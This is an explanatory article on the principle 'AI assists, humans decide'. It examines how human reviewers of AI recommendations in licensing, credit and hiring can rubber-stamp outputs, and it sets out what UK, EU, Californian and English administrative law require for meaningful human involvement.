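# "AI assists, humans decide": human review of AI recommendations in regulated decisions

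## What the principle claims and which decisions it covers

"AI assists, humans decide" is shorthand for a principle that regulators, public bodies and regulated firms invoke when they use artificial intelligence in decisions about people and businesses. An AI system may score, sort, summarise or recommend, but a person makes the decision and answers for it. For example, a licensing authority might receive 10,000 applications a year, about 45 every working day. An AI system recommends granting or refusing each one, and an officer looks at the recommendation and signs the decision. If an applicant asks who made the decision, the authority names the officer.

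The principle claims that the AI's output does not settle the outcome and that a named person with legal authority does. One can hold without the other. An officer who has the proper delegation but signs every recommendation unread lets the AI settle the outcome. If a temporary clerk reworks each file from scratch but has no delegated power to refuse a licence, the AI does not settle the outcome, but nobody with authority has decided it either.

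The claims also need different proof. Anyone can check the officer's authority from a delegation document and a signature. To tell whether the AI settled the outcome, a reviewer would need to know whether this officer would still have refused this applicant if the AI had recommended "grant". The signature is not evidence of that, and the lack of such evidence causes most of the difficulty in the subject.

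### How assistance can settle a case

A recommendation, in the broad sense, is anything the AI gives the person who decides, such as a score, a ranking, a sorting of cases into streams (triage), a summary of the file, a proposed outcome or a full draft decision. The reviewer is the person who, according to the organisation, sees the recommendation and then makes the decision. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives a general account of how recommendations steer reviewers. It was published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data. Before the reviewer sees a recommendation, the system has selected the relevant data and drawn inferences from them, so the reviewer chooses among options that the system has framed.

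If officers refuse nearly everyone who scores above 70 out of 100, that threshold in effect determines the outcome, even though officers formally make the decision. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, deployed the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which placed suspects at low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say on custody or rehabilitation, but according to the EDPS they frequently followed the tool. The EDPS relies on observers' accounts and gives no count of how often officers departed from the score, so the case illustrates the concern but doesn't show how often officers deferred to the tool. The Court of Justice of the EU responded to this concern in its 2023 ruling on the credit bureau SCHUFA, which broadened what counts as an automated decision. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) summarises the ruling as holding that one company's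 score can itself be an automated decision when the lender who uses it "draws strongly" on it.

When places are limited, a ranking can decide who gets one. If an authority can issue only 300 street-trading licences, applicants ranked below the point where the officer stops reading get no licence, and there is no individual refusal for the officer to reconsider. Even without a cap, rank determines how long applicants wait, and an ice-cream seller whose licence arrives in September has missed the season. Recruitment works the same way. *Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026), an assessment of an AI recruitment tool for a municipality, insists that "Why was the candidate rejected?" is a question about a whole process, with its criteria, competition and decisions, rather than about an algorithm.

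Triage splits the caseload, which can hide the cases that people no longer decide. Suppose the system is confident about 8,000 of the 10,000 applications and sends the other 2,000 to officers for close study. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on discrimination by AI, includes the objection that the uncertain cases get human judgement while the confident ones may get rubber-stamp approval, meaning that someone approves them without weighing them. Binns and Veale, in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, raise the same problem for data protection law, where some people may receive automated decisions even though human input is adequate in general. If the confident cases were rubber-stamped, the authority could truthfully describe 2,000 careful reviews even though the other 8,000 applicants had received none.

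Some designers use an asymmetric rule. *AllotNet* (2026), which proposes a model for allocating humanitarian aid, lets the system build a queue for human review but forbids it to reject anyone on its own. The rule does little, however, for an applicant at the bottom of a queue that staff never finish.

Summaries influence decisions less conspicuously. If a file contains an old fraud conviction and, forty pages later, the appeal judgment that quashed it, a summary that includes the conviction but omits the appeal will lead a conscientious officer to refuse, freely but wrongly. Because the summary proposed no outcome, the officer had no recommendation to disagree with, so a record of disagreements could not reveal the error. A draft decision puts pressure on the officer by making it easier to agree. The refusal letter already includes reasons, so the officer can agree with a click, but disagreeing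 requires writing new reasons and perhaps defending them to a manager.

The EDPS recommends that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should by default treat the system as if it were operating autonomously and oversee it accordingly. This does not make every decision-support tool a decision-maker, and the EDPS does not claim that it does. Putting the burden on the organisation seems fair because, unlike the applicant, it can find out how its officers behave.

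### Approving each case and supervising the system

Organisations use "human in the loop", "human on the loop" and "human oversight" almost interchangeably. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose to distinguish them by the person's causal role. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution; they call this a gate. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default and the person can stop or change them; they call this a switch.

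The licensing officer is a gate, because no licence or refusal goes out without the officer's signature. Suppose the authority changes one setting so that each refusal goes out after 48 hours unless the officer objects. The officer may see the same screen and read just as many files, but is now a switch, able to stop a refusal but not needed to approve it. If the officer is ill for a week, the original system stops, but the modified one keeps issuing refusals. On an established scale of automation levels, the move from approval to veto is one more increment. Baum and Laux argue that this move changes the human role in kind, and the example of the officer's illness suggests they are right.

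Supervising the system as a whole is even further from the principle. A manager who reads the monthly figures and adjusts the threshold for refusal may do a great deal of good, but only for future applicants. An authority with such a manager but no signing officer has human oversight of its AI, but doesn't meet the principle that a person decides each case.

Baum and Laux define a gate to include any mandatory sign-off, however routine it has become, so a gate may still be an empty formality. They state explicitly that a person in the right position also needs the capacity, information and authority to use that position effectively.

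### Terms for measuring a review

An override is a reviewer's decision that differs from the AI's recommendation. An override log records each recommendation, the reviewer's decision and, where they differ, the reason. An audit trail is the broader set of records from which an outsider can reconstruct who decided what, when and on what basis.

Suppose 500 of the 10,000 recommendations are wrong, and the officers override 300 recommendations, 200 of them wrong and 100 right.

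| Term | Meaning | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Override rate | Share of all recommendations that reviewers override | 300 of 10,000, or 3% |
| Catch rate | Share of wrong recommendations that reviewers override | 200 of 500, or 40% |
| False override | Override of a recommendation that was right | 100 cases |

The other 300 wrong recommendations become signed decisions. The authority can read the override rate from its log, but it can't calculate the catch rate that way, because in ordinary operation nobody knows which 500 recommendations were wrong. It can instead test reviewers with seeded errors, which are deliberately wrong recommendations placed among real ones to see whether the reviewer notices. If reviewers let these errors through, one possible cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. An excessive workload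 can produce the same result.

### From the French law of 1978 to Article 22

The legal idea is almost fifty years old. The French parliament adopted a data protection law in December 1977, and it became law the following month. Under Article 2 of the final text, printed as the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), no court decision that involves judging a person's conduct may rest on an automated profile of that person. An administrative or private decision of the same kind, such as whether to grant a licence, may draw on such a profile if it is not the only basis. Article 3 gave people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results that an organisation uses against them.

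The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive adopted only the weaker rule. Its Article 15 gave people a right not to be subject to a decision with legal or other significant effects if that decision rested "solely" on automated processing meant to evaluate them, for example their creditworthiness or conduct. In *Minding the machine*, the legal scholar Bygrave (2000) noted that a very strict reading of "solely" would leave the article with no practical effect, since humans write the programs and hardly any decision would qualify. He proposed that a decision is solely automated when no person actively exercises real influence on the outcome, even if the decision formally bears someone's name. He also doubted that an organisation could escape the article merely by labelling an output as advice if it was likely to act on that advice. Both points apply to the officer who signs recommendations without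 reading them.

Article 22 of the EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, keeps the rule and explicitly mentions profiling. The article does not apply if someone is genuinely involved before the decision, because the decision is then not solely automated. If a contract or the individual's explicit consent permits a solely automated decision, the individual can still demand human intervention, express a point of view and contest the result. "AI assists, humans decide" refers to human involvement before the decision. A right to reach a human afterwards is valuable, but if an authority offers only this, the machine still makes the decision.

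The law is still changing in both the UK and the EU. According to Rijo, the UK replaced its version of Article 22 in February 2026 with rules that permit most significant automated decisions, subject to safeguards. Those safeguards depend on whether there was "meaningful human involvement", which roughly means that a person really influences the decision and can change it before it takes effect. The European Commission proposed reworking Article 22 itself. A draft from the member states appeared to drop that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a European digital rights network. The states agreed their position on the wider package in October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026).

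### New Zealand's guidance for regulators

New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation states the principle in *Responsible AI in Action* (2026), its guidance for senior leaders of regulatory bodies. The ministry reserves decisions that affect rights, obligations or public trust for authorised decision-makers. Its list of "points of consequence", where human involvement matters most, covers licensing decisions, enforcement action, compliance assessments and anything open to review, appeal or challenge.

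All 10,000 decisions in the licensing example fall inside that list. The authority can still use an AI recommendation, but an officer's signature is not enough. The ministry's condition is that officers understand the system well enough to question it, and can explain and defend their decisions independently of what the AI suggested. A shorter companion, the Ministry for Regulation's *AI in Regulation*, assigns the fast work of scanning, sorting and summarising to AI and the slow work of weighing evidence and applying the law to people. The ministry also warns that decisions can drift toward automation "without anyone making a conscious choice to allow it". Its checklist covers whether the organisation has defined the points for override and keeps audit trails.

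The guidance distinguishes between predictive and generative AI, which carry different risks. Predictive AI produces scores and classifications from past data, so a licensing model trained on inconsistent or unfair decisions will tend to repeat them. Generative AI produces summaries and drafts, which can contain false statements worded as if they were certain.

Both of its case studies are cautious. Since June 2025 the Department of Conservation has run an assistant that searches long statutory documents, many of them scanned, and answers staff questions with citations to the originals. About 30 of a possible 80 to 100 staff use it repeatedly. Hutt City Council uses AI to summarise correspondence, look up policy and help with triage, while authorised officers make the statutory decisions and can override the AI at any time. As the Ministry for Regulation describes them, neither tool recommends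 granting or refusing anything. The ministry reports time savings and staff impressions but gives no figures on how often officers rejected the AI's output. An officer can easily remain the decision-maker when the AI only finds the right page of a policy. That is harder in the licensing example, and these cases offer little evidence about it.

The problem is the ministry's list of lower-risk uses, which includes triage by risk indicators and checks for missing information. The leaders' summary of the Ministry for Regulation's *Responsible AI in Action* describes triage as helping staff see which cases need attention first, while people still decide what to do. Triage in that sense is fairly harmless, but an authority that let officers sign the 8,000 high-confidence cases in batches would probably call that triage too. Completeness checks raise a similar problem. If the software returns an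 application as incomplete because it missed a certificate on page 12, the applicant has no licence, but the authority has not recorded a refusal, no officer has put their name to one, and the applicant may have nothing to appeal.

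## What laws and official guidance require of the reviewer

The New Zealand ministry's conditions are advice for senior leaders, but in the UK, the EU and California, what the reviewer does has legal consequences. Under data protection rules in all three, the special rules on automated decisions don't apply if a person's part in the decision is real enough. The human oversight duties in the EU's AI Act, however, cover certain uses of AI even when a person makes the decision. English administrative law, which courts use to check public authorities, also requires officials to find out enough to decide rationally.

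Together, these rules support six working conditions for the reviewing officer, although they were not written as a checklist: the officer reviews the case before the decision takes effect, has authority to change the decision, understands the system, sees the relevant facts, has enough time, and does all this in every case. The rules support some of these conditions more strongly than others, and their support is weakest for having enough time.

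### The UK threshold

The UK rules are in Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, the domestic version of the EU regulation. Parliament added them through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and they have applied since 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". A decision is significant if it has a legal effect on the person or a similarly significant one. Parliament did not define "meaningful", but anyone assessing the involvement must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or behaviour.

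Article 22B restricts solely automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity. The organisation needs either the person's explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a contract or law that calls for the decision. The article also stops organisations from justifying such decisions by "recognised legitimate interests", which are purposes the law approves in advance. Otherwise, an organisation can automate significant decisions if it has a lawful basis for using the data and provides the four safeguards in Article 22C. It must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

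Article 22D lets the Secretary of State, with Parliament's approval, make regulations specifying that a described kind of human involvement does or does not count as meaningful. A government could use this power to declare that signing a batch list is enough, and a later government could reverse that. Parallel provisions for police and other law enforcement bodies, under the heading *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), came fully into force on the same day. They also apply the test of meaningful involvement when someone reconsiders a decision.

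The licensing authority's decisions are significant when the applicant is an individual. But if the ice-cream seller trades through a limited company, Article 22C gives the company no safeguards, however little attention the officer paid, because data protection law protects people, not companies. The company would have to rely on licensing law, any right of appeal and administrative law.

### The ICO's draft and its status

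The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has tried to specify what "meaningful" requires. The ICO (2026) consulted on draft guidance from 31 March to 29 May. After the consultation, the ICO's *Technology* page, which tracks guidance in development, still listed the project at the drafting stage, with a final version due in winter 2026. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming", so the March text was still a draft at that point. According to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the previous guidance remains available until the new version is final.

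The law firm Burges Salmon, in *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms*, reports that regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the ICO to produce a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, reports that the ICO also opened a call for evidence in October on AI agents, which can book, buy or share data for someone, and will use the answers in the code. The ICO will take the code into account when it enforces the law. For now, the draft guidance is the best public indication of the regulator's view, though some of its wording may change.

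The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) is the chapter that deals with the reviewer (ADM stands for automated decision-making). It has five criteria. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
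- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The list is not exhaustive, and the reviewer should apply it "every time they make a decision about a person". Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. Human work on designing the system or entering the data is not enough either, because the people who do it don't reconsider the result for a particular applicant.

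If a licensing authority carefully reviews 2,000 applications but only samples a few hundred of the 8,000 with high-confidence recommendations, it cannot describe all 10,000 decisions as human ones. It must either provide the Article 22C safeguards for the unsampled cases or have an officer consider each file.

Rijo notes that the ICO uses "must", "should" and "could" to separate legal requirements from good practice. The draft chapter says human involvement "must" come before the organisation applies the decision, while the reviewer can still change the recommendation, and "must" be active rather than a token gesture. It uses "should" for the five criteria, so a firm with a poorly trained reviewer could argue that it had fallen short of good practice without breaking the law. That argument looks weak when the reviewer doesn't understand the score at all, but the draft leaves room for it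 in less extreme cases.

The ICO's example of adequate involvement is quite undemanding. An automated clocking-in system flags an employee for being late a set number of times, and an HR manager reviews the data before deciding whether to issue a warning. This works because lateness is easy to check. The manager can look at the recorded times and ask whether the clock was wrong or the employee had permission. A licensing officer who sees only "high risk, 78" has much less to review. The ICO partly recognises this difference in its draft, where it warns that profiling is often so complex that reviewers struggle to explain or challenge the result.

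The ICO's draft is also relevant to the completeness checks that the New Zealand ministry treats as lower risk. According to the ICO, a system that merely applies a simple rule set by a person does not make a decision of its own. Its example is a business that chooses which payment cards to accept and lets software reject the rest. An authority could argue that the same applies to software that returns any application without a safety certificate. But software that searches a scanned bundle for the certificate does more than apply the rule. It analyses the applicant's documents and could wrongly report that the certificate is missing, so it would be safer to have an officer check the bundle before returning the application.

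According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO wanted organisations to train reviewers to be sceptical of the output and to give them a sense of how often the system could be wrong. It also wanted reviewers to have the authority to override the output and to feel confident that nobody would penalise them for doing so. Formal authority alone may not give them that confidence, for example if a manager questions every override.

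### What a firm gains by claiming that a person decides

A firm that successfully claims meaningful involvement doesn't have to provide the Article 22C safeguards. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives employers an explicit choice between involving a person meaningfully in each decision about each candidate and automating the decision with the safeguards in place.

Both choices are legitimate, but a firm may claim the first while doing something closer to the second, and so avoid the considerable safeguards that the second requires. Under the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the firm must explain the particular decision, including the factors that contributed to it, and repeating a general privacy notice is not enough. If the applicant challenges the result, the firm normally has a month to act, with up to two more for complex or multiple requests. Someone with suitable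 training and authority must reconsider the case, using the original facts and anything new that the applicant supplies.

The draft calls this later review "human intervention" and reserves "human involvement" for what people do while the organisation is making the decision. Many other documents, including the Dutch guidance discussed below, use the terms interchangeably. Under the ICO's distinction, an appeals team, however good, is a safeguard for automated decisions and doesn't count as human involvement in them.

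Suppose the licensing authority openly automates 10,000 decisions and the licensing statute allows this. The system refuses 1,000 applicants, and 200 of them ask for a human. Officers then review only those 200 files closely, though the authority must also explain every decision. Genuine review of all 10,000 would cost far more. The cheapest arrangement, which is unlawful, is for officers to click through all 10,000 recommendations while the authority tells applicants that a person decided. This avoids the cost of both real review and the safeguards.

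It is also hard for an applicant to detect that an authority has wrongly placed its decisions outside Article 22C. The explanation that would prompt a challenge is one of the article's safeguards, so the authority may never send it. The refused applicant receives a letter signed by an officer and has little reason to ask about software. An applicant openly refused by a machine has a right to a careful human review. One refused by an officer who did not read the file is worse off, because on paper that review has already happened.

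The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, states that only 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data, and 10% of large ones, reported using automated decision-making in 2024. It notes that many organisations instead classify their systems under more favourable labels, such as "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics". It infers that true automated decision-making is rare because many systems retain some human involvement.

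That inference largely assumes that the label is accurate. In the ICO's own inquiry into recruitment, most employers believed their tools only supported decisions, but the evidence indicated that they were using them to make solely automated decisions. The impact assessment cites a survey in which 84% of organisations said they check automated outputs and 67% reported significant checking. Those answers show that organisations know they are supposed to check, but don't establish that a reviewer could change the result or had looked properly at each case.

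### Article 22 in the EU

The UK now generally permits solely automated decisions with significant effects, whereas in the EU, regulators read Article 22 of the GDPR as a general prohibition on them. The exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent, and decisions authorised by EU or national law with suitable protections. An EU firm therefore usually loses more than a British firm by admitting that its decisions are automated. It may have no lawful way to make them, which gives it an even stronger reason to say that a person is involved.

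Article 22 does not list what a reviewer must do, but European regulators have covered some of this in guidelines. According to the guidelines' passage on human intervention, quoted in an older ICO post, the reviewer must have "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision" and should thoroughly assess the relevant data. The regulators apply much the same standard to human involvement before the decision, and warn organisations not to fabricate human involvement to avoid Article 22. Rijo links an €825 million fine on Uber to automated decisions under the article.

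Because of the SCHUFA ruling on credit scores, having a real reviewer is not always enough for an EU organisation that buys a score from outside. The organisation needs to know how much its reviewers rely on the score, as well as whether they have the power to disagree with it.

### The AI Act and automation bias

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems by risk. It classifies many systems used in recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits, policing and migration as high-risk. Articles 14 and 26 divide oversight duties between the provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it.

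Article 14 requires the provider to build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing it must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, spot anomalies and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to decide not to use the system in a given case, to disregard or reverse its output, and to stop it safely.

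The same list requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the possible tendency to rely automatically or too much on the output, "in particular" where a system gives information or recommendations to people who make decisions. But the duty is only to make awareness possible. A provider could add a warning to the screen and a page on automation bias to the manual, and officers could read both and still approve everything. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum rate at which overseers must catch errors, or expressly require anyone to measure that rate.

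The Act sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a camera against a database. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify the match before the deployer acts on it. The law can exempt some police, migration and border uses where it considers this requirement disproportionate. The two-person rule is unusually concrete and shows that legislators can require more than awareness. It does not guarantee that the two checks are independent, because the second person may know what the first concluded.

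Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. A public body that buys a compliant system can still break this rule by assigning oversight to a junior officer who has no power to depart from the recommendation. The article does not mention time, but the word "support" is probably the best basis in the Act for a duty to give reviewers enough of it.

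Unlike Article 22, the AI Act generally still applies when a person makes the final decision. Its high-risk list covers systems that evaluate candidates or creditworthiness, whether or not a recruiter or lender approves the result. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk and do not materially influence the outcome, for example because they only perform a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The exemption never covers a listed system that profiles individuals, even if a firm describes it as preparatory, which rules out most tools that score people.

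Article 14 also does not establish that humans decide. A supervisor who watches a stream of automatic decisions and can stop the system may satisfy it. In Baum and Laux's terms, the Act can accept a switch, while "AI assists, humans decide" needs a gate. A deployer's compliance with the AI Act therefore does not prove that a person decided each case. The street-trading licence is probably not on the high-risk list anyway, since the entry on public services concerns essential benefits and services.

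The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the listed high-risk uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on 2 December 2027 for those uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery. On that timetable, deployers do not yet have to comply with Articles 14 and 26, but Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime.

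### The Dutch authority's five factors

The Dutch Data Protection Authority has produced guidance on human intervention in algorithmic decisions. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a Dutch government notice, reports that the guidance followed a public consultation and groups its examples and questions under people, technology, design, process and governance. The intervention should serve a practical purpose and not be merely symbolic. These five headings are helpful because a review can fail for reasons that have little to do with the reviewer. The licensing authority could have problems under each of them.

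The officer needs to know licensing law and have some idea of which errors the system makes. An experienced officer might notice that it treats a change of address as a sign of instability even though market traders often move, but a temporary worker with a two-hour induction probably would not notice this.

If the system produces a score of 78 without reasons, the officer can agree or disagree but can't easily check how it got there. Reasons would help if they reflect what drove the score. A fluent explanation that a second model writes afterwards could make things worse, because the officer may spend the available time checking the wrong facts.

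The screen's design can make agreeing with the recommendation easier than overriding it, as the ready-made refusal letter can. To counter this, the authority could require a short reason for either choice, or show the reviewer the file before the recommendation.

The officer has to see the case while there is still time to change the result, and may need to contact the applicant. Workload matters too, because an officer who investigates a doubtful case falls behind if the daily target assumes that officers agree with the AI almost every time.

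A senior person has to be responsible for the review arrangement and act when it fails. That includes deciding who trains reviewers, who can change the refusal threshold, and who investigates if one office accepts every recommendation. Otherwise, each department can reasonably think another is responsible for the problem, since IT runs the software, licensing signs the letters and the legal team wrote the policy.

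The factors interact, so an organisation can't make up for a bad process with good people alone. A well-trained officer with a clear screen will still struggle to review a file properly in three minutes.

### California's definition

California's privacy regulator has written rules on automated decision-making technology, and businesses that use it for significant decisions must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. "Substantially replaces" means that a business uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement.

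Human involvement has three requirements. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision, must review and analyse the output together with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision, and must have authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. A recruiter who can reject the software's ranking still fails the first requirement if they don't know what the ranking measures, and the second if they don't read the CVs.

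California's reference to other information goes further than the corresponding point in the UK draft, in which the ICO asks reviewers to take into account the relevant data and factors "on which the decision was based". In the earlier example, the file held an old fraud conviction and the appeal judgment that quashed it. If the system missed the judgment, an officer who checks only what the system used will find nothing wrong. Under California's wording, the reviewer also has to look at the judgment if it is relevant, which it surely is.

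The incentive is similar to the UK's. If human involvement meets the definition, the business avoids duties such as giving notice before use, offering a right to opt out in many cases and providing access to information about how it used the technology. An earlier draft of the rules also covered technology that substantially facilitated a human decision, for instance by producing a score that the person used as a key factor. The regulator dropped that wording, so a business can rely heavily on a score and stay outside the rules if its reviewer meets the three parts of the definition.

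The rules cover decisions by private businesses in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, so they would not apply to a California licensing agency. The definition would still be a sensible test for such an agency to use, because a manager can observe whether the officer opened the file, understood the score and had the power to reject it.

### The duty to inquire

Public authorities have obligations that private firms do not. In England, one of these covers what an official must find out before using a statutory power. In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, a post on the UK Constitutional Law Association's blog, Huq (2026) argues that this obligation applies to AI recommendations even when Article 22C does not apply because human involvement is meaningful.

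The duty takes its name from a 1976 dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. The council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensives. After an election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils before the school year started. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The Secretary of State thought the council was acting unreasonably and directed it to carry out the original plan.

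In the House of Lords, Lord Diplock considered whether the Secretary of State had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The right question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead, not whether the Secretary of State thought the selection procedure satisfactory. He knew about the teachers' threat but had not established whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers, so he had not informed himself adequately.

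Later courts limited this duty. Huq explains that in *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), the High Court let the authority decide, in the main, what inquiries to make and how far to take them. A claimant can't win just by showing that another inquiry would have been sensible. The court applies the *Wednesbury* standard, named after a 1947 case, and intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed. The missing information must be so important that the decision is irrational without it. In *Balajigari* (2019), the Court of Appeal added that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is to have the relevant information.

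Huq argues that when an AI recommendation materially influences a decision, the official's duty of reasonable inquiry should cover the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. In practice, the official must know whether the tool's output addresses the question in the statute and how often the tool errs. How much inquiry is enough depends on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the tool.

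A reviewer can easily overlook the difference between what a score predicts and what the law requires them to decide. Suppose an officer must decide under a licensing statute whether an applicant is a "fit and proper person" to trade, and developers trained the system on past complaints. A score of 78 then predicts that customers will complain. Complaints have some connection with fitness, but a trader on a busy seafront will attract more of them than an equally honest one on a quiet street. An officer who treats the score as an answer to the statutory question has made the mistake Lord Diplock described, by answering a different question from the one Parliament asked. Reading the file carefully won't necessarily correct this mistake if the officer believes that 78 measures fitness.

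For an officer deciding whether to refuse a licence, the useful error rate is the rate among recommended refusals, preferably for similar applicants. In the earlier example, 500 of 10,000 recommendations were wrong, or 5%. Suppose 1,000 of the recommendations were refusals, and 300 of those were wrong. The error rate would then be 30% for refusals and about 2% for grants. An officer who knows only that the system is "95% accurate" will trust a recommended refusal far too much.

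No individual file contains that figure. The authority has to collect it across many cases, which fits awkwardly with a duty that courts developed around single decisions. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* examines whether claimants can use the *Tameside* duty, together with equality law, to challenge decisions when public bodies lack such systemic information. The Court of Appeal's 2020 decision in *Bridges*, on facial recognition by South Wales Police, is encouraging for those claimants. The court held that the force had breached its equality duty because it had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. Officers checked matches before acting on them, but those checks did not make up for this failure. *Bridges* concerned a different duty, so it supports Huq's argument only by analogy.

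Huq reads Paul Craig, who wrote the textbook *Administrative Law*, as arguing that the duty to inquire should be stricter where AI contributes significantly to a decision. Craig doubts that the *Wednesbury* standard is enough and suggests more searching review where AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq agrees that authorities may need to inquire further but sees no need for a new standard, because the existing test already covers information that is central to a rational decision. Information about a tool becomes central when an authority relies substantially on it.

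An authority that never asked what its system measures should lose under either approach. The two would probably give different answers where the authority made some inquiry but not a very good one. Suppose it obtained the supplier's report of 95% accuracy, based on applications in another city, and never tested the system locally. Under *Plantagenet Alliance*, a court could accept that a reasonable authority might have been satisfied with the report. Craig's approach would allow the court to examine more closely whether the other city's traders were comparable and how many refusals were wrong.

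Huq's argument is easier for a court to adopt because it needs no change to the threshold. Craig's suits the supplier's report better, and that is likely to be the more common problem, since few authorities will buy a system without asking about its accuracy. Stricter review would be difficult because judges would have to assess error measures and test samples. Williams, in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making*, lists technical choices about metrics among the challenges for administrative law, along with opacity and errors that spread at scale. She thinks the law will have to become more nuanced to deal with them. The Supreme Court judge Sales (2025) also gave a lecture on where judicial review is adequate for scrutinising AI in government and where it is not yet adequate.

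It would be unreasonable to expect each officer to validate the software before each of the day's 45 decisions. The authority can test it once, repeat the test when the system or the applicants change, and give officers the results in a form they can use. The officer can then focus on the applicant and on any sign that the case is one the tool handles badly. This arrangement fails if the procurement team doesn't pass the test results on to officers.

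### Six conditions for a working review

The legal sources agree most clearly on the reviewer's authority. Under the UK, EU and Californian rules, a reviewer exercises human judgement only if they can change the outcome. The UK draft is the most explicit about timing.

To be competent, the officer has to know the subject, such as licensing law, and enough about the tool to judge when to distrust it. The relevant facts include the file itself, not only the system's summary of it. The ICO's draft and the European guidelines suggest this, and California's wording is clearer. The officer should also be able to ask an applicant for an explanation if it could change the result.

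The requirement to give reviewers enough time is mostly inferred. A rule that the reviewer must analyse the output and the relevant facts makes little sense if nobody could do so in the time allowed. If a single officer handles 45 applications in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, each file gets ten minutes, with no time left for breaks, phone calls or writing new reasons for an override. Ten minutes may be plenty for renewing an uncontested licence, but it is not enough for a long file with a conviction and an appeal judgment. An authority should work out how long a competent officer needs for each type of case and staff the work accordingly, or admit that it is automating some of the decisions.

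The UK draft also explicitly calls for attention to every case, and Article 22 and California's definition apply to individual decisions. The AI Act allows system-level oversight, and much of a tool's reliability can also be assessed at that level.

| Working condition | UK data protection law | EU law | California's rules | English duty to inquire |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review before the decision takes effect | Explicit "must" in the March 2026 draft guidance | Follows from GDPR Article 22, which concerns how the organisation makes the decision | Implied: the reviewer makes or changes the decision | Explicit: the official must inquire before deciding |
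| Authority to change it | Draft guidance | European guidelines on Article 22; AI Act Articles 14 and 26 | Explicit | A matter for the statute and the delegation |
| Competence | Draft guidance: logic, outputs, limitations and risks | European guidelines; AI Act Articles 14 and 26, including awareness of automation bias | Explicit: must know how to interpret and use the output | On Huq's argument: what the tool measures and how often it errs |
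| Access to the relevant facts | Draft guidance: the data and factors behind the decision | European guidelines: the relevant data | Explicit: the output and any other relevant information | Explicit: the information needed to answer the statutory question |
| Enough time | Implied by the need to assess each decision | Implied by "support" in AI Act Article 26 | Implied by the need to review and analyse | Implied by the need for reasonable inquiry |
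| Attention to every case | Draft guidance: spot checks are insufficient | GDPR Article 22 applies to each decision; the AI Act permits supervision of the whole system | The definition applies to each decision | Facts of each case; tests of the tool can serve many cases |

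## Arguments about why a human should decide

People who argue that a human should decide usually want a person to correct the machine's errors, answer for the outcome, or give the affected person a hearing. A review can serve one of these purposes and fail the other two, so whether it is too weak depends on which purpose it is meant to serve.

### What a human decision is for

If the purpose of human review is to correct errors, it should be judged by how many errors it catches and how many right recommendations it wrongly overrides. In the earlier example, the officers fix 200 of the 500 wrong recommendations but wrongly override 100 right ones, so the number of wrong decisions falls only from 500 to 400. With 200 false overrides, it would not fall at all. The EDPS largely has this purpose in mind when it defines effective oversight as involvement with a tangible, positive effect on outcomes.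 But correcting errors doesn't require a human. If a second program caught 300 of the errors with fewer false overrides, anyone who cared only about errors should prefer the program.

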